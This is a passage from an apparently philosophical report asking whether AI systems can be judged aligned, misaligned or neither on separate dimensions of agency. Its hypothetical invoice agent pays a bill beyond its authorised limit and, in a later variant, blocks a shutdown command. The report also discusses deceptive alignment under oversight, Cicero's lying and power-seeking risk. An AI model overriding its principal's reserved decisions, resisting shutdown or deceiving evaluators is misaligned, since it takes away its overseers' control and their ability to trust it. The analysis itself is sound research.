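# Whether an AI system can be aligned on one dimension of agency and neither aligned nor misaligned on another

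## Agency profiles and alignment verdicts

AI alignment is the match between what an artificial system does or aims at and what a user, designer or operator wants from it, or what a moral standard requires of it. Researchers mostly judge a system as a whole to be aligned or misaligned. But philosophers and AI researchers now tend to treat agency, roughly the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, as several features that each come in degrees, and to describe a system by its level on each. Such a description is called an agency profile, and each feature is a dimension of agency. A profile might record how firmly a system seeks particular outcomes, how much it does without instructions, how far ahead it plans, and whether it has any representation of itself.

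The two habits are in tension. If agency has dimensions, can a system be aligned on one of them and neither aligned nor misaligned on another? If such partial judgments make sense, can they all hold at once, or do they reduce to one judgment on the whole system? Someone could give a verdict for each dimension, allow only an overall verdict, or divide verdicts by the standard people apply and the task instead.

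A chat model with no tools produces text when a user types something and otherwise does nothing. If someone asks it how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, one can sensibly ask whether the reply aims at what that person wanted or contains padding that keeps the conversation going. It is harder to judge whether the model is aligned in its autonomy, meaning in what it does on its own initiative, because it does nothing on its own initiative. Its developer could truthfully report a million conversations without one unwanted act of initiative, but an inanimate object would never commit such an act either. The model's record could mean that it is aligned in its autonomy, or only that there is nothing to judge.

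### From a yes-or-no property to a profile

The word "agent" has had a loose meaning in AI from early on. Bent (2025), in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces it to a 1973 paper on the actor model of computation and describes how its use grew rapidly in the 1990s. By 1995, the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings distinguished two notions of agent. The weak notion covered autonomy, social ability, responsiveness and initiative, and the stronger one added properties such as belief, intention and obligation. They also warned that "agent" might become a "noise term". Language models have not made the meaning clearer. Bent compares two recent conference papers, one in which the agents are language models in a hierarchy that makes medical decisions, and another in which they are reinforcement learners (programs that learn by trial and reward)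 playing hide and seek.

One response is to set a threshold for agency, as Bent does. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and maintain an up-to-date representation of the environment's state across interactions. A basic chatbot does not meet this threshold. Because the threshold does not distinguish between systems on the same side of it, Bent then grades those that pass on five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity and temporal coherence. Several frameworks from 2023 and 2024 had already treated agency as a spectrum with more than one dimension.

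The philosopher Leonard Dung has a more general argument for it. According to Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, an account that admits either humans alone or nearly every animal and AI system, and that allows no degrees, has almost nothing to say about how the things it admits differ. He therefore treats a system's profile as a point in a space of five dimensions. One consequence concerns comparisons. "System A has more agency than system B" is literally true, on his account, only if A is at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one:

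$$a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad a_j > b_j \text{ for some } j.$$

This is a partial order, so many pairs of systems can't be ranked. Dung sees this as an advantage because it stops people from asking which of two very different systems is "more of an agent" when the question has no good answer.

### Three lists of dimensions

Dung's most basic dimension is goal-directedness. A system has it minimally when there are states that it aims for in many kinds of situation and restores when something disturbs them. "Aims" is a modest word here. It is enough that attributing the goal helps people to predict, understand or control what the system does, as it does with bacteria and with chess programs. A pocket calculator does not qualify, because nobody predicts it any better for supposing that it wants to get the sums right. High goal-directedness takes what psychologists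 call goal-directed control. The system represents how valuable each outcome $o$ is and, separately, how actions lead to outcomes, and picks the action $a$ with the highest expected value:

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,V(o).$$

A system under habitual control has only learned which actions tend to bring reward in which situations, and it does not represent outcomes when it acts.

For Dung, autonomy starts with the ability to initiate one's own behaviour. Animals have this ability, as do video-game characters that keep acting in their virtual world without being told to. A television lacks it, and so does ChatGPT, which waits for a prompt. The behaviour of a highly autonomous system, such as a cat, must also depend enough on learning, and little enough on a designer, that the system can acquire goals nobody gave it.

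Efficacy is the power to affect the world without an intermediary. A system has none if a human must carry out whatever it suggests. It has a little if it acts while a human supervises and corrects it, or if it acts only in a virtual world, and a lot if it acts on the physical world unaided. Dung accepts the implication that a person with locked-in syndrome has diminished agency in this one respect. Planning begins with sensitivity to instrumental value, which means the system has learned to do things that bring no reward in themselves but make a later reward possible. Reinforcement learners have this sensitivity because their training favours cumulative reward over immediate reward. Systems at the high end make coherent plans over long periods.

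Dung sets a threshold for intentionality, the capacity to act for reasons, but no clear level above it. He thinks a system meets the threshold if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them. By beliefs he means informational states that are distinct from the system's motivations, combine with one another and change with the evidence. He leaves open whether these conditions are necessary. Humans meet the threshold, and perhaps some intelligent animals do too. He also holds that the four dimensions other than goal-directedness all presuppose a minimal degree of it, which bears on whether a system can have more than one alignment verdict.

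In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, written with regulators in mind, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate AI agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapt the autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At A.0 a system can act only as its principal (the person or people directing it) dictates, and at A.5 it performs every task without oversight. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and how much that environment matters. A system that only observes gets E.0. For other systems, the impact may be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, and the environment may be simulated, mediated by humans or physical. Constrained impact in a simulated environment gets E.1, and each step up in impact or environment adds one point. A constrained robot in the physical world and an intermediate adviser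 acting through people therefore both get E.3. Goal complexity ranges from a single goal with a direct route, through many subgoals that the system must balance and sequence, to goals that it generates for itself. Generality ranges from a single task to the whole range of human cognitive work.

They then score four systems: the Go program AlphaGo, a chat model without tools, a language model with tools, and a self-driving car.

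| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tool use) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo scores 3 on autonomy because it chooses its moves without oversight, though people start and end the games. It scores 1 on efficacy because it changes only a simulated board. Waymo scores 4 on both because it drives on real roads, where its effects are hard to undo, but it can only drive. The scores are illustrations from April 2025 and cover systems that were not new even then, so they are not ratings of current models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile changes whenever a developer adds tools, memory or a new deployment.

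On these scores, Dung's rule for comparisons ranks only three of the six pairs of systems, even though no score is missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has more agency than either AlphaGo or ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo has more than AlphaGo. The rule doesn't rank Waymo against Claude, because Waymo scores higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. Nor does it rank ChatGPT-3.5 against AlphaGo or Waymo.

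Dung says that a language model without extra equipment lacks both autonomy and efficacy, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 on each. They define the terms differently, though they agree that the model waits for a prompt and affects the world only through its readers. Dung's autonomy is mainly about who starts the behaviour, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's is about how much the system then does without direction. They also count influence through a reader towards efficacy. A claim that a model is "aligned in its autonomy" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which definition of autonomy it uses.

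The AI researcher Richard Ngo listed six traits to help work out which advanced systems would try to gain power over people. The traits are self-awareness (the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world), planning (it considers many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones), consequentialism (it ranks plans by the value of their outcomes), scale (its choices are sensitive to effects far away and far in the future), coherence (it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best) and flexibility (it adapts its plans as circumstances change). Ngo treats each trait as a spectrum and expects systems to score high on some and very low on others. A calculator probably has none of the six, while a satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic is consequentialist to a limited extent.

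Of the three lists, only Ngo's includes self-awareness. The closest item on Dung's is reflection on one's own reasons, which he places under intentionality, but a system could represent itself as an object in the world without reflecting on any reasons. Ngo's example of a system that might lack self-awareness is a very capable language or physics model, trained on abstract third-person data, whose detailed picture of the world does not include the model itself or its outputs.

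For questions about alignment, four dimensions carry most of the weight.

- Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system seeks out certain states across situations and restores them when something disturbs them. Goals matter on all three lists, and most definitions of alignment mention goals, objectives or something close to them.
- Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without anyone prompting, directing or supervising it step by step. The wording is broad on purpose, so that it covers both starting and steering.
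- Planning horizon is how far ahead a system chooses actions for the sake of later results. Dung has it under planning, Ngo splits it between planning and scale, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the length of a plan as one rough measure of goal complexity.
- Self-modelling is the degree to which a system represents itself, its situation and the effects of its own behaviour. Only Ngo lists it. It belongs here all the same, because a capable system could plausibly lack it, and because some charges of misalignment (that a system hides its aims from its overseers, for instance) are hard to make sense of if the system has no representation of itself.

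Efficacy and generality affect how much damage a misaligned system could cause more than they affect whether it is misaligned. Intentionality involves a long dispute over what beliefs and reasons are, but most questions about alignment verdicts can be raised without settling it.

### Four definitions of alignment

An alignment verdict is a judgment that a system is aligned or misaligned with a stated target. The target is whatever the system ought to match, such as a user's intentions or a moral standard. It needs to be stated because the verdict can change with it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) imagines Bob, who maximises paper clips and builds Fred, who does the same. Fred is fully aligned with Bob so long as he keeps trying to maximise paper clips, even if his efforts kill Bob. The verdict could be different if the target were what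 the rest of humanity wants.

A dimension-relative verdict is further restricted to a single dimension of agency, as in "aligned with the user's intentions as regards planning horizon", while an overall verdict is not. Restricted verdicts are not new. Carlsmith calls a system "PS-aligned" if it engages in no misaligned power-seeking, and he allows that such a system could be misaligned in other ways. But power-seeking is a kind of behaviour, not a dimension of agency. A system that never seeks power also passes Carlsmith's test without further questions, as in the example of the developer's million conversations.

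What does "aligned" mean, then? Four answers are in use, and they pick out different things about a system.

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's language model alignment team, defines alignment by intention. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI system aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The system must have the aim of doing what H wants, under that description. An assistant who buys apples because it thinks H likes them is therefore aligned even if H prefers oranges, since it is trying to do what H wants and is only mistaken about what that is. More knowledge or skill would make the assistant better but not more aligned. Christiano calls this definition extremely imprecise, in part because it is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI system.

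A second definition is based on goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes Richard Ngo and Adam Bales as holding that goals are misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective". Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) had earlier given a similar definition in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, equating misaligned goals with "very undesirable" ones. The "very" matters because without it, as Thorstad points out, a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned.

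Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that comes from problems with the system's objectives, rather than from false beliefs or a lack of skill. A fully aligned system shows no such behaviour on any input that the laws of physics permit, while a practically aligned one shows none on the inputs it will actually receive. He admits that the line between objectives and these other causes is not clean. For example, a trading system might try to make money but have false beliefs about which stocks will rise. Given those beliefs, its owners would rather it tried to *lose* money, so in a sense it is trying to do something they do not want. Carlsmith thinks that calling it aligned anyway requires some common-sense reading of its objectives and capabilities taken together.

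Thorstad quotes a final, mixed definition from a 2024 paper by Dung. On this definition, an aligned model pursues goals, has values *or* optimises an objective function corresponding to those its designers want it to have. (Thorstad's quotation has "desires" where "designers" must be meant.) Dung adds that a misaligned model is one that is not aligned.

For many purposes the differences do not matter. Thorstad picks the version about goals "for simplicity" and expects most of his argument to carry over to the others. They do matter in the following case, adapted from Carlsmith. An AI system runs an electrical grid. Its designers intend it to supply towns A and B, but a problem with its objectives makes it send power only to town A during a certain kind of storm. This report adds two details to Carlsmith's case: no such storm comes while the system is in service, and the system represents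 loads, lines and weather but nothing about the people it works for.

On Carlsmith's definition, the grid system is not fully aligned, because it would go wrong on a possible input, but it is practically aligned, because that input never arrives. On the definition by goals, if the system has the goal of cutting off town B in such storms, it is misaligned whatever the weather, because that goal is just as undesirable on a sunny day. Dung's mixed definition also suggests that the system is misaligned, since the goal is not the one its designers wanted. But that definition joins its alternatives with "or". If the designers trained the system on exactly the right objective function and it still picked up the wrong goal, one alternative may hold while another fails, and the definition, at least as Thorstad quotes it, does not settle which one counts.

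Christiano's remarks from 2018 and 2021 lead to different verdicts on the grid system. In 2018 he wrote, in parentheses, that at very low levels of capability, for example when an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with H, "it may not be meaningful to ask" whether the assistant is aligned with H. The grid system cannot recognise anybody, so on this view it is neither aligned nor misaligned. In an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP, he said that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want it to do. The grid system is not trying to do anything under the description "what somebody wants", so by this definition it is misaligned. It would remain misaligned even after an engineer had repaired its objectives and both towns had power in all weathers. That result is odd, and Christiano was speaking off the cuff, so the 2018 remark is the safer guide to his view.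 Still, it is very easy to move from "not trying to" to "misaligned" and overlook the possibility that the system is neither aligned nor misaligned.

### Misaligned, not aligned, and neither

A system is misaligned if it has a goal, motive or pattern of behaviour of the relevant kind that conflicts with the target. A system with nothing of the relevant kind is neither aligned nor misaligned, just as a stone is neither polite nor rude. "Not aligned" is therefore broader than "misaligned", because it covers both kinds of system.

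"Neither" is also different from "slightly misaligned" and from "nobody knows". The system with the excessive regard for green tea is slightly misaligned, so it has a verdict. If an engineer cannot tell whether a model has some hidden goal, the question still has an answer.

Definitions of alignment yield different verdicts on a pocket calculator, which has no goals according to Dung's account of agency. If "misaligned" just means "not aligned", as in Dung's mixed definition, the calculator would seem to be misaligned, because it has no goals, values or objective function that could correspond to anyone's wishes. Under Carlsmith's definition, the calculator is fully aligned, as is a brick, because something without objectives never misbehaves due to problems with its objectives. Ngo and Bales's definition applies only to goals, so it doesn't cover the calculator. Christiano's 2018 remark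 implies that the calculator is neither aligned nor misaligned.

Dung and Carlsmith would presumably reply that they were not writing about calculators, since Dung defines alignment for AI models and Carlsmith is concerned with systems capable enough to threaten humanity. That reply is fair, but it limits in advance which systems the definition applies to, and so implicitly treats the rest as neither aligned nor misaligned. This works tolerably well for overall verdicts, where it is enough to exclude systems without goals. It works much less well for verdicts on a single dimension, because a system can have many goals and still have little or nothing on some other dimension. If such a system is neither aligned nor misaligned, that is true only on that dimension, and it can still be aligned or misaligned on others. A verdict lapses when it fails because something it presupposes is missing.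 Exactly what has to be missing is harder to determine than the calculator example suggests.

If alignment is the absence of unwanted behaviour, the chat model in the wine stain example is aligned in its autonomy, but only in the sense that the brick is. If alignment requires initiative that suits the user, and everything else counts as misaligned, the model is misaligned for not doing something nobody asked it to do. If "neither" is also an available verdict, the developer can count the good answers as evidence of alignment in the model's goals and leave the entry for autonomy blank. Leaving it blank depends on using Dung's notion of autonomy, because a model of this kind scored 2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which is enough autonomy to assess.

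## The case for a separate verdict on each dimension

A developer who credits the chat model with good answers and leaves the entry for its autonomy blank is already judging it one dimension at a time. Suppose that every alignment verdict should take this form. A verdict then needs a system $s$, a dimension of agency $d$ and a target $t$, and it has one of three values:

$$V(s,d,t)\in\{\text{aligned},\ \text{misaligned},\ \text{no verdict}\}.$$

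"No verdict" is a finding about the system, and an inspector has to establish it just as she would the other two.

Most judgments about AI systems have fewer argument places than $V$. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook calls a system adversarial with respect to a person if it behaves as though it were maximising something that depends on her acting against her own considered goals. A video recommender that does best when a user stays up later than she meant to is adversarial with respect to her, though perhaps not with respect to someone who is happy to watch all night. The predicate has a place for the user, much as $V$ has one for the target, but none for a dimension, and Crook applies it to the whole recommender.

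There is some reason to think that a claim about alignment needs to specify more than a system and a target. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that working conceptions of alignment often differ over what people are trying to align, as well as what they are trying to align it with. On one conception, a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks that users give it, so a developer aligns a vision model by getting it to describe pictures accurately. Two people could agree about what users want and still disagree about whether that model is aligned, because one is judging its descriptions and the other its goals. The paper doesn't propose dimensions of agency as the remedy, but specifying the dimension would clear up some of these disagreements.

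### An agent that pays invoices

A firm uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. The finance director has told it to pay any bill up to £5,000 and to refer anything larger to her. The agent checks bills against orders, pays genuine suppliers the right amount by the due date, and retries payments that bounce. These are the outcomes she wants. But referrals take days, and when a £9,000 bill from a real supplier is about to fall due, the agent pays it without asking. It plans a week ahead, so it will hold back a payment due on Friday if paying sooner might leave too little for Thursday's wages. It keeps track of bills, balances, suppliers and approval rules, but it has no representation of itself as something that somebody could shut down.

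If the target is what the director wants, the agent is aligned on goal-directedness, because it seeks the states she wants and restores them when something goes wrong.

It is misaligned on autonomy because it makes a decision she had reserved for herself. If she had approved the £9,000 payment, the same money would have reached the same supplier on the same day, and she would have had no complaint. The law has long recognised this kind of fault in people who act for others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend agency law as a guide to AI agents, and list scope of authority and the duty of loyalty as separate principles. A clerk can be entirely loyal to a firm and still spend more of its money than he is allowed to.

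One way to test whether autonomy can be judged separately is to hold everything else fixed and change only who decides. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses a similar method in experiments on human judgment, with scenarios that vary how self-directed an AI system is while its efficacy, generality and goal complexity stay the same. This is easier to do with descriptions than with working systems, but it shows that the question about autonomy can at least be asked separately.

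The agent is aligned on planning horizon because it delays payments for the sake of the wages, as the director would. If it got the date of the wages wrong and a payment bounced, it would still be aligned, because it would be planning on her behalf, though badly. *ConflictBench* (2026), a test of what AI systems do when human welfare conflicts with their tasks or their own survival, also distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. When a system fails to rescue somebody, the grader uses the system's written reasoning to decide whether it tried and miscalculated or put its own survival first. A miscalculation counts as alignment success with insufficient capability. But each failed run gets only one alignment label, so the benchmark doesn't judge alignment separately on each dimension.

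The invoice agent gets no verdict on the remaining dimension, self-modelling. A system is usually judged misaligned on this dimension if it resists shutdown or hides what it is from its overseers. *ConflictBench* treats it as a sign of misalignment when a system reasons that acting would stop it from functioning and so from helping more people later. The invoice agent never reasons this way, but the same is true of a spreadsheet, so the absence of such reasoning doesn't show that the agent is aligned.

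It would be too strong to say that the agent has no self-model at all. It couldn't plan a week of payments without representing what each payment does to the balance, and self-modelling includes representing the effects of one's own behaviour. What it lacks is narrower. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, divides self-awareness into four abilities:

- knowing facts about systems like oneself;
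- self-location, which is knowing that certain facts apply to oneself and acting accordingly;
- introspection, which is learning about oneself from internal information;
- self-reflection, which is evaluating oneself and changing as a result.

In Ward's example of missing self-location, a system knows that certain systems should send their users regular updates but doesn't know that it is one of them, so it sends none. The invoice agent could likewise have picked up from its training data that firms shut agents down, without representing this as a fact about itself. Its blank entry belongs under self-location with respect to shutdown. Anyone who gives verdicts by dimension will therefore probably have to split some dimensions further.

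The blank also means that the firm can't infer from the agent's record whether a later version would resist being turned off. Suppose the firm ends the agent's session every evening and starts another in the morning, and the agent hasn't resisted in a hundred evenings. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), whether an agent resists being turned off depends in part on whether the thing being turned off is the thing with the goals. A later version that took itself to be the underlying model, with the same goals in every session, would lose nothing when a session ended, but one that took itself to be today's session might try to stay on.

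### Three meanings of "aligned on autonomy"

These verdicts assume a particular meaning of "aligned on autonomy", and the phrase has at least three.

- *Use*: the system uses its autonomy as its principals want.
- *Level*: it has as much autonomy as they want.
- *Goals*: the goals that its autonomy makes possible are the right ones.

The verdicts so far have been about how the invoice agent uses its autonomy. An agent can be aligned in how it uses its autonomy but not in how much it has, or the reverse. An agent that referred every £40 stationery bill to the director would never misuse its autonomy, but it would have much less autonomy than she wanted when she bought it.

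Questions of level have a simple structure. Let $\ell_d(s)$ be the system's level on dimension $d$, and let $L_d(t)$ be the set of levels that the target allows. The system is aligned on that dimension if

$$\ell_d(s)\in L_d(t)$$

and misaligned if not. Nothing here requires the level to be above zero. If the principals want none of the capacity, a system with none is exactly right. If they want some, it has too little. If they don't care, any level will do. In each case there is a verdict, so on this reading a missing capacity never makes one lapse.

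Some designers aim for very low levels. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a system called Scientist AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) describes it as maximising one component of agency and minimising two others. The hope is that it could meet many of the needs that people now bring to frontier models without the risks of advanced agents. Ward quotes an earlier description by Bengio of "AI scientists" that have no goal and do not plan. A system built to that description would be aligned on its level of planning because it would do none, as intended. Similarly, whether the invoice agent should have an idea of shutdown depends on what the director wants. If she simply wants to turn the agent off whenever she likes, she may prefer it to have no idea that she can. If she wants it to hand over its pending payments before the office closes for Christmas, it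 has too little self-modelling for the job.

The highest level on a scale can also be the wrong one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that full autonomy is not a desirable goal, because the principal loses control, unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are significantly limited and robustly aligned. How much autonomy is acceptable therefore depends on the system's efficacy and on how well aligned it is in other respects. An evaluator can give a separate verdict on the level of autonomy, but only after looking at the other dimensions.

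A verdict on level may also be more about the developer than the system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision about how far an agent will operate without its user. If the firm buys an agent designed to ask about everything, it has bought the wrong product. It would be odd to call the agent misaligned for that, at least on the usual definitions of alignment, which are about what a system intends, pursues or does.

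The third meaning concerns goals that only systems with certain capacities can have. A highly autonomous system, in Dung's sense, can acquire goals that nobody gave it, and a system that plans far ahead can have long-term goals. A system that models itself can have what *How to Count AIs* calls indexical goals, which the agent regards as achieved only if it achieves them itself. The invoice agent pays the £9,000 bill to pursue a goal that the firm gave it. It has acquired no goals of its own, so on this reading there is nothing to judge under autonomy.

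| Dimension | Use | Level | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | aligned | aligned | aligned |
| Autonomy | misaligned | misaligned | no verdict |
| Planning horizon | aligned | aligned | aligned |
| Self-modelling, as regards shutdown | no verdict | depends on what the director wants | no verdict |

The agent is misaligned on autonomy because the director wants it to act alone only up to £5,000 and it acts alone above that. In the table, she is assumed to be content with how persistent it is and with its one-week horizon.

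The case for separate verdicts is strongest when each verdict is about how the system uses a capacity. Such a verdict concerns the system's own conduct, and it doesn't apply when the system lacks that capacity. This explains how a system can be neither aligned nor misaligned on a dimension. A verdict on the level of a capacity always applies, so it can't explain this. Verdicts on goals all concern one dimension, and a critic could fairly say that sorting them by the capacity each goal depends on adds little.

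The autonomy row also depends on the definition of autonomy. The table assumes a broad one, under which the invoice agent has plenty of autonomy to misuse. Under the narrower definition in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), an agent is autonomous only if nobody retains authority over its pursuit of its goals, wherever those goals came from. A self-driving car counts as delegated rather than autonomous if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. The invoice agent would be delegated too, because the director still has authority over what it pays. The £9,000 payment would then be a breach of its mandate, not a misuse of autonomy.

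### Risks, oversight questions and verdicts

Philosophers and governance researchers already use individual dimensions of agency to separate questions about a system. Dung does this for moral status, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. A system without minimal goal-directedness has no interests grounded in agency. Long-range planning adds interests in the system's future, which may bear on whether killing it would be wrong. The ability to reflect on and endorse those interests may be what makes them matter morally. Dung doesn't commit to the view that agency is enough for moral status, but he uses the dimensions to specify which aspect of agency would have to be enough.

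Dung treats power-seeking in the same way. A system without goals won't systematically accumulate power. One that waits for prompts can't keep up a conflict with people who have noticed it, and one that relies on people to act for it loses its influence when they stop helping. Taking over would probably also require planning far ahead. Dung is less sure how acting for reasons matters, since a system that can revise its goals might be harder to predict or less inclined to seek power. He adds that a system without autonomy or efficacy can still be dangerous, because people can misuse it or it can deceive them.

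Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attach a different question about oversight to each of their four dimensions. Autonomy affects how closely someone should watch the system. Periodic review may be enough at level 1, while level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override the system. Efficacy affects how much harm the safeguards must prevent, and generality affects whether rules for one sector are enough. Goal complexity affects how evaluators can check that the system is aligned. They can compare a document summariser's output with summaries written by people, but long plans and trade-offs between competing values call for more elaborate methods. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss checking alignment under goal complexity but treat the other three dimensions mostly as matters of control and potential harm, which is a difficulty for the case for separate verdicts.

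Ward comes closer: he proposes three necessary conditions for an AI system to be a person and links each to a different part of the alignment problem. The first is agency, which a system has to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour to achieve coherent goals across a range of general environments. Agents can learn the wrong goals, either because they exploit badly specified feedback or because a goal that looked right in training turns out to be different in a new environment.

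The second condition is theory of mind, the capacity for states such as beliefs about other people's beliefs. A person must also be able to use this capacity to communicate in language. Ward calls it "dual-use" because a system needs it both to care about people's preferences for their own sake and to manipulate people. His examples include Cicero, Meta's system for the board game Diplomacy, which explained its silence by telling another player it was on the phone to its girlfriend.

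Self-awareness is the third condition. Ward links it to deceptive alignment, in which a system with misaligned goals behaves well under oversight so that it can seek power later. Such a system must at least be able to work out what kind of system it is and whether it is being evaluated or has been deployed. Self-reflection raises a further problem, because a system that can evaluate its own goals might change them, and coercive control might give it a reason to. Ward knew of no tests for self-reflection in AI systems at the time of writing, and he found the evidence inconclusive on whether any current system is a person.

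Dung links dimensions of agency to risks, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link them to questions about oversight, and Ward gives them roles in arguments about risk. None of them says that a system can be aligned on one dimension and neither aligned nor misaligned on another, so that claim needs its own defence.

Ward's account of theory of mind suggests a reason to judge each dimension separately. A system that can't represent people's preferences can't use them to manipulate people, and it can't care about people for their own sake either. Being aligned and being misaligned on this dimension both require the same capacity. Calling the system aligned because it doesn't manipulate anyone would give it credit that it could only earn with the capacity it lacks.

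Separate verdicts also help the director decide what to do. If she learns only that her agent is misaligned, she doesn't know whether to retrain it, shorten its plans or ask the bank to block large payments. If she learns that it is misaligned on autonomy, she has reason to ask the bank. Recording "no verdict" for the agent's conduct around shutdown becomes useful if the firm later gives it access to logs of its own sessions so that it can plan around maintenance. An entry of "aligned" would suggest that someone had already tested this conduct, whereas "no verdict" lets the director see that the upgrade has created something to test.

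A system that is neither aligned nor misaligned on one dimension can still be unsafe. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* argues that capable AI agents pose a greater alignment risk if they lack moral autonomy, which includes sensitivity to right and wrong, because they are less likely to arrive at moral behaviour on their own.

### A precedent from moral responsibility

In the philosophy of blame, Shoemaker's *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015) develops a theory on which a person can be open to one kind of assessment and exempt from another. It starts from people towards whom others often feel ambivalent, including people with clinical depression, dementia, psychopathy, autism or intellectual disabilities, who seem responsible in some ways and not in others. Shoemaker explains this by distinguishing three kinds of responsibility, each of which requires its own capacities.

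Attributability concerns a person's character, and the responses that go with it are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns her judgments about reasons, and goes with pride and regret. Accountability concerns her regard for other people, and goes with gratitude and anger. *Responsibility from the Margins* (Talbert 2016), a review of the book, describes three cases. Psychopaths can deserve disdain for their cruelty, but they are neither answerable nor accountable for it, because they have serious difficulty seeing other people's interests as reasons and their capacity for empathy is impaired. Some people with high-functioning autism may be answerable without being accountable, because they can weigh reasons but have difficulty with empathy. Some people with mild intellectual disabilities may be accountable without being answerable. It may be unfair to criticise their poor moral judgment,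 but it can be fair to ask them to feel what they have done to somebody.

*Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard 2021) applies theories of responsibility directly to machines, and Tigard has since discussed AI as a possible new case of marginal agency. The parallel with alignment needs only the structure of Shoemaker's theory, so it doesn't require anyone to blame a machine. One part of that structure carries over well. A psychopath who is exempt from accountability gets no mark for his regard for others, rather than a good one, and he can still get a bad mark for his character. The invoice agent's entries for self-modelling and autonomy are related in the same way.

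Other parts of Shoemaker's account apply less well to alignment. He identifies a distinct object for each kind of responsibility, and he can appeal to emotions that people already feel. Alignment verdicts on separate dimensions can have distinct objects too: the outcomes the agent seeks, the decisions it makes alone, what it gives up now for later, and what it does with facts about itself. But people have no settled practice of responding differently to each, and an engineer who tests an agent may well record a single pass or fail.

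The kinds of responsibility are also more independent than the dimensions of agency. Someone can be accountable for hurting a friend on a whim, even if the whim reveals nothing about his character. On Dung's account, by contrast, a system that lacks goals lacks every other dimension of agency too.

Talbert himself doubts that lacking a capacity always exempts someone from blame. According to Shoemaker, the anger involved in holding someone accountable expresses a demand that the wrongdoer appreciate what he has done, so directing it at a psychopath is pointless. Talbert replies that a kind of anger can be a fitting response to cruelty even if the cruel person could never understand it. A similar objection applies to the invoice agent. Suppose it learns to block a certain command because bills go unpaid whenever someone issues it. The command shuts the agent down, but the agent doesn't represent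 this. Many people would say that the agent resists shutdown and is misaligned. A defender of separate verdicts can agree that it is misaligned, but on autonomy, because it has overridden the director's decision, and still leave self-modelling blank. That answer is reasonable, but it only works because the fault can be recorded on another dimension.

The philosopher Angela Smith rejects Shoemaker's division. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), a reply to an article he published before the book, she argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Shoemaker had suggested that a feature is attributable to someone if it helps to explain her motives and attitudes in moral matters. Smith objects that obsessive-compulsive disorder does this too, and most people don't hold anyone responsible for having it. Similarly, a dimension of agency isn't misaligned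 just because it helps to explain a fault. The invoice agent pays the £9,000 bill early partly because it plans far enough ahead to see that the bill will be late. The fault isn't in its planning, because the director would have had no objection to the same foresight if the agent had used it to warn her.

Smith also thinks that some apparent differences in kind are only differences in seriousness. She discusses Shoemaker's example of George, who in one version gives his wife Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary and in another has several affairs. Shoemaker takes Martha's disappointment in the first case and her fury in the second as signs of two kinds of responsibility. Smith thinks George is answerable in both cases, and that they differ only in that the affairs are much worse.

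Someone who gives separate alignment verdicts can accept nearly all of this. They can say that alignment is one relation rather than four, that of matching what the director wants, and that she wants several things: certain outcomes, a say in large payments, and enough cash for the wages. But they can't accept that the agent's possible faults differ only in seriousness. If the agent pays £5,001 to the right supplier without asking, a block at the bank will stop it from happening again. The block won't help if the agent knowingly pays £4,999 to a fraudster, because that payment is within its authority and the fault lies in what it was trying to achieve.

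## The case for one verdict on the whole system

An agent doesn't necessarily need two alignment verdicts just because a payment over the limit and a payment to a fraudster need different repairs. A garage can find worn brakes and a cracked windscreen on the same car and fix them in different ways, but it still judges the whole car to be either fit for the road or not. Alignment could work the same way. The dimensions of agency would help an engineer find faults, but only the whole system would be aligned or misaligned.

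One reason to give a single verdict on the whole system is that the other dimensions of agency seem to depend on its goals. Another is that the acceptable level of one capacity can depend on the system's level of another. There is also an old argument in ethics that nobody can fully have one virtue without having the rest.

### Do the other dimensions depend on goals?

On Dung's account, a system without goal-directedness scores zero on the other four dimensions. If $g$ is goal-directedness and $d$ is any of the others,

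$$\ell_d(s)>0 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_g(s)>0.$$

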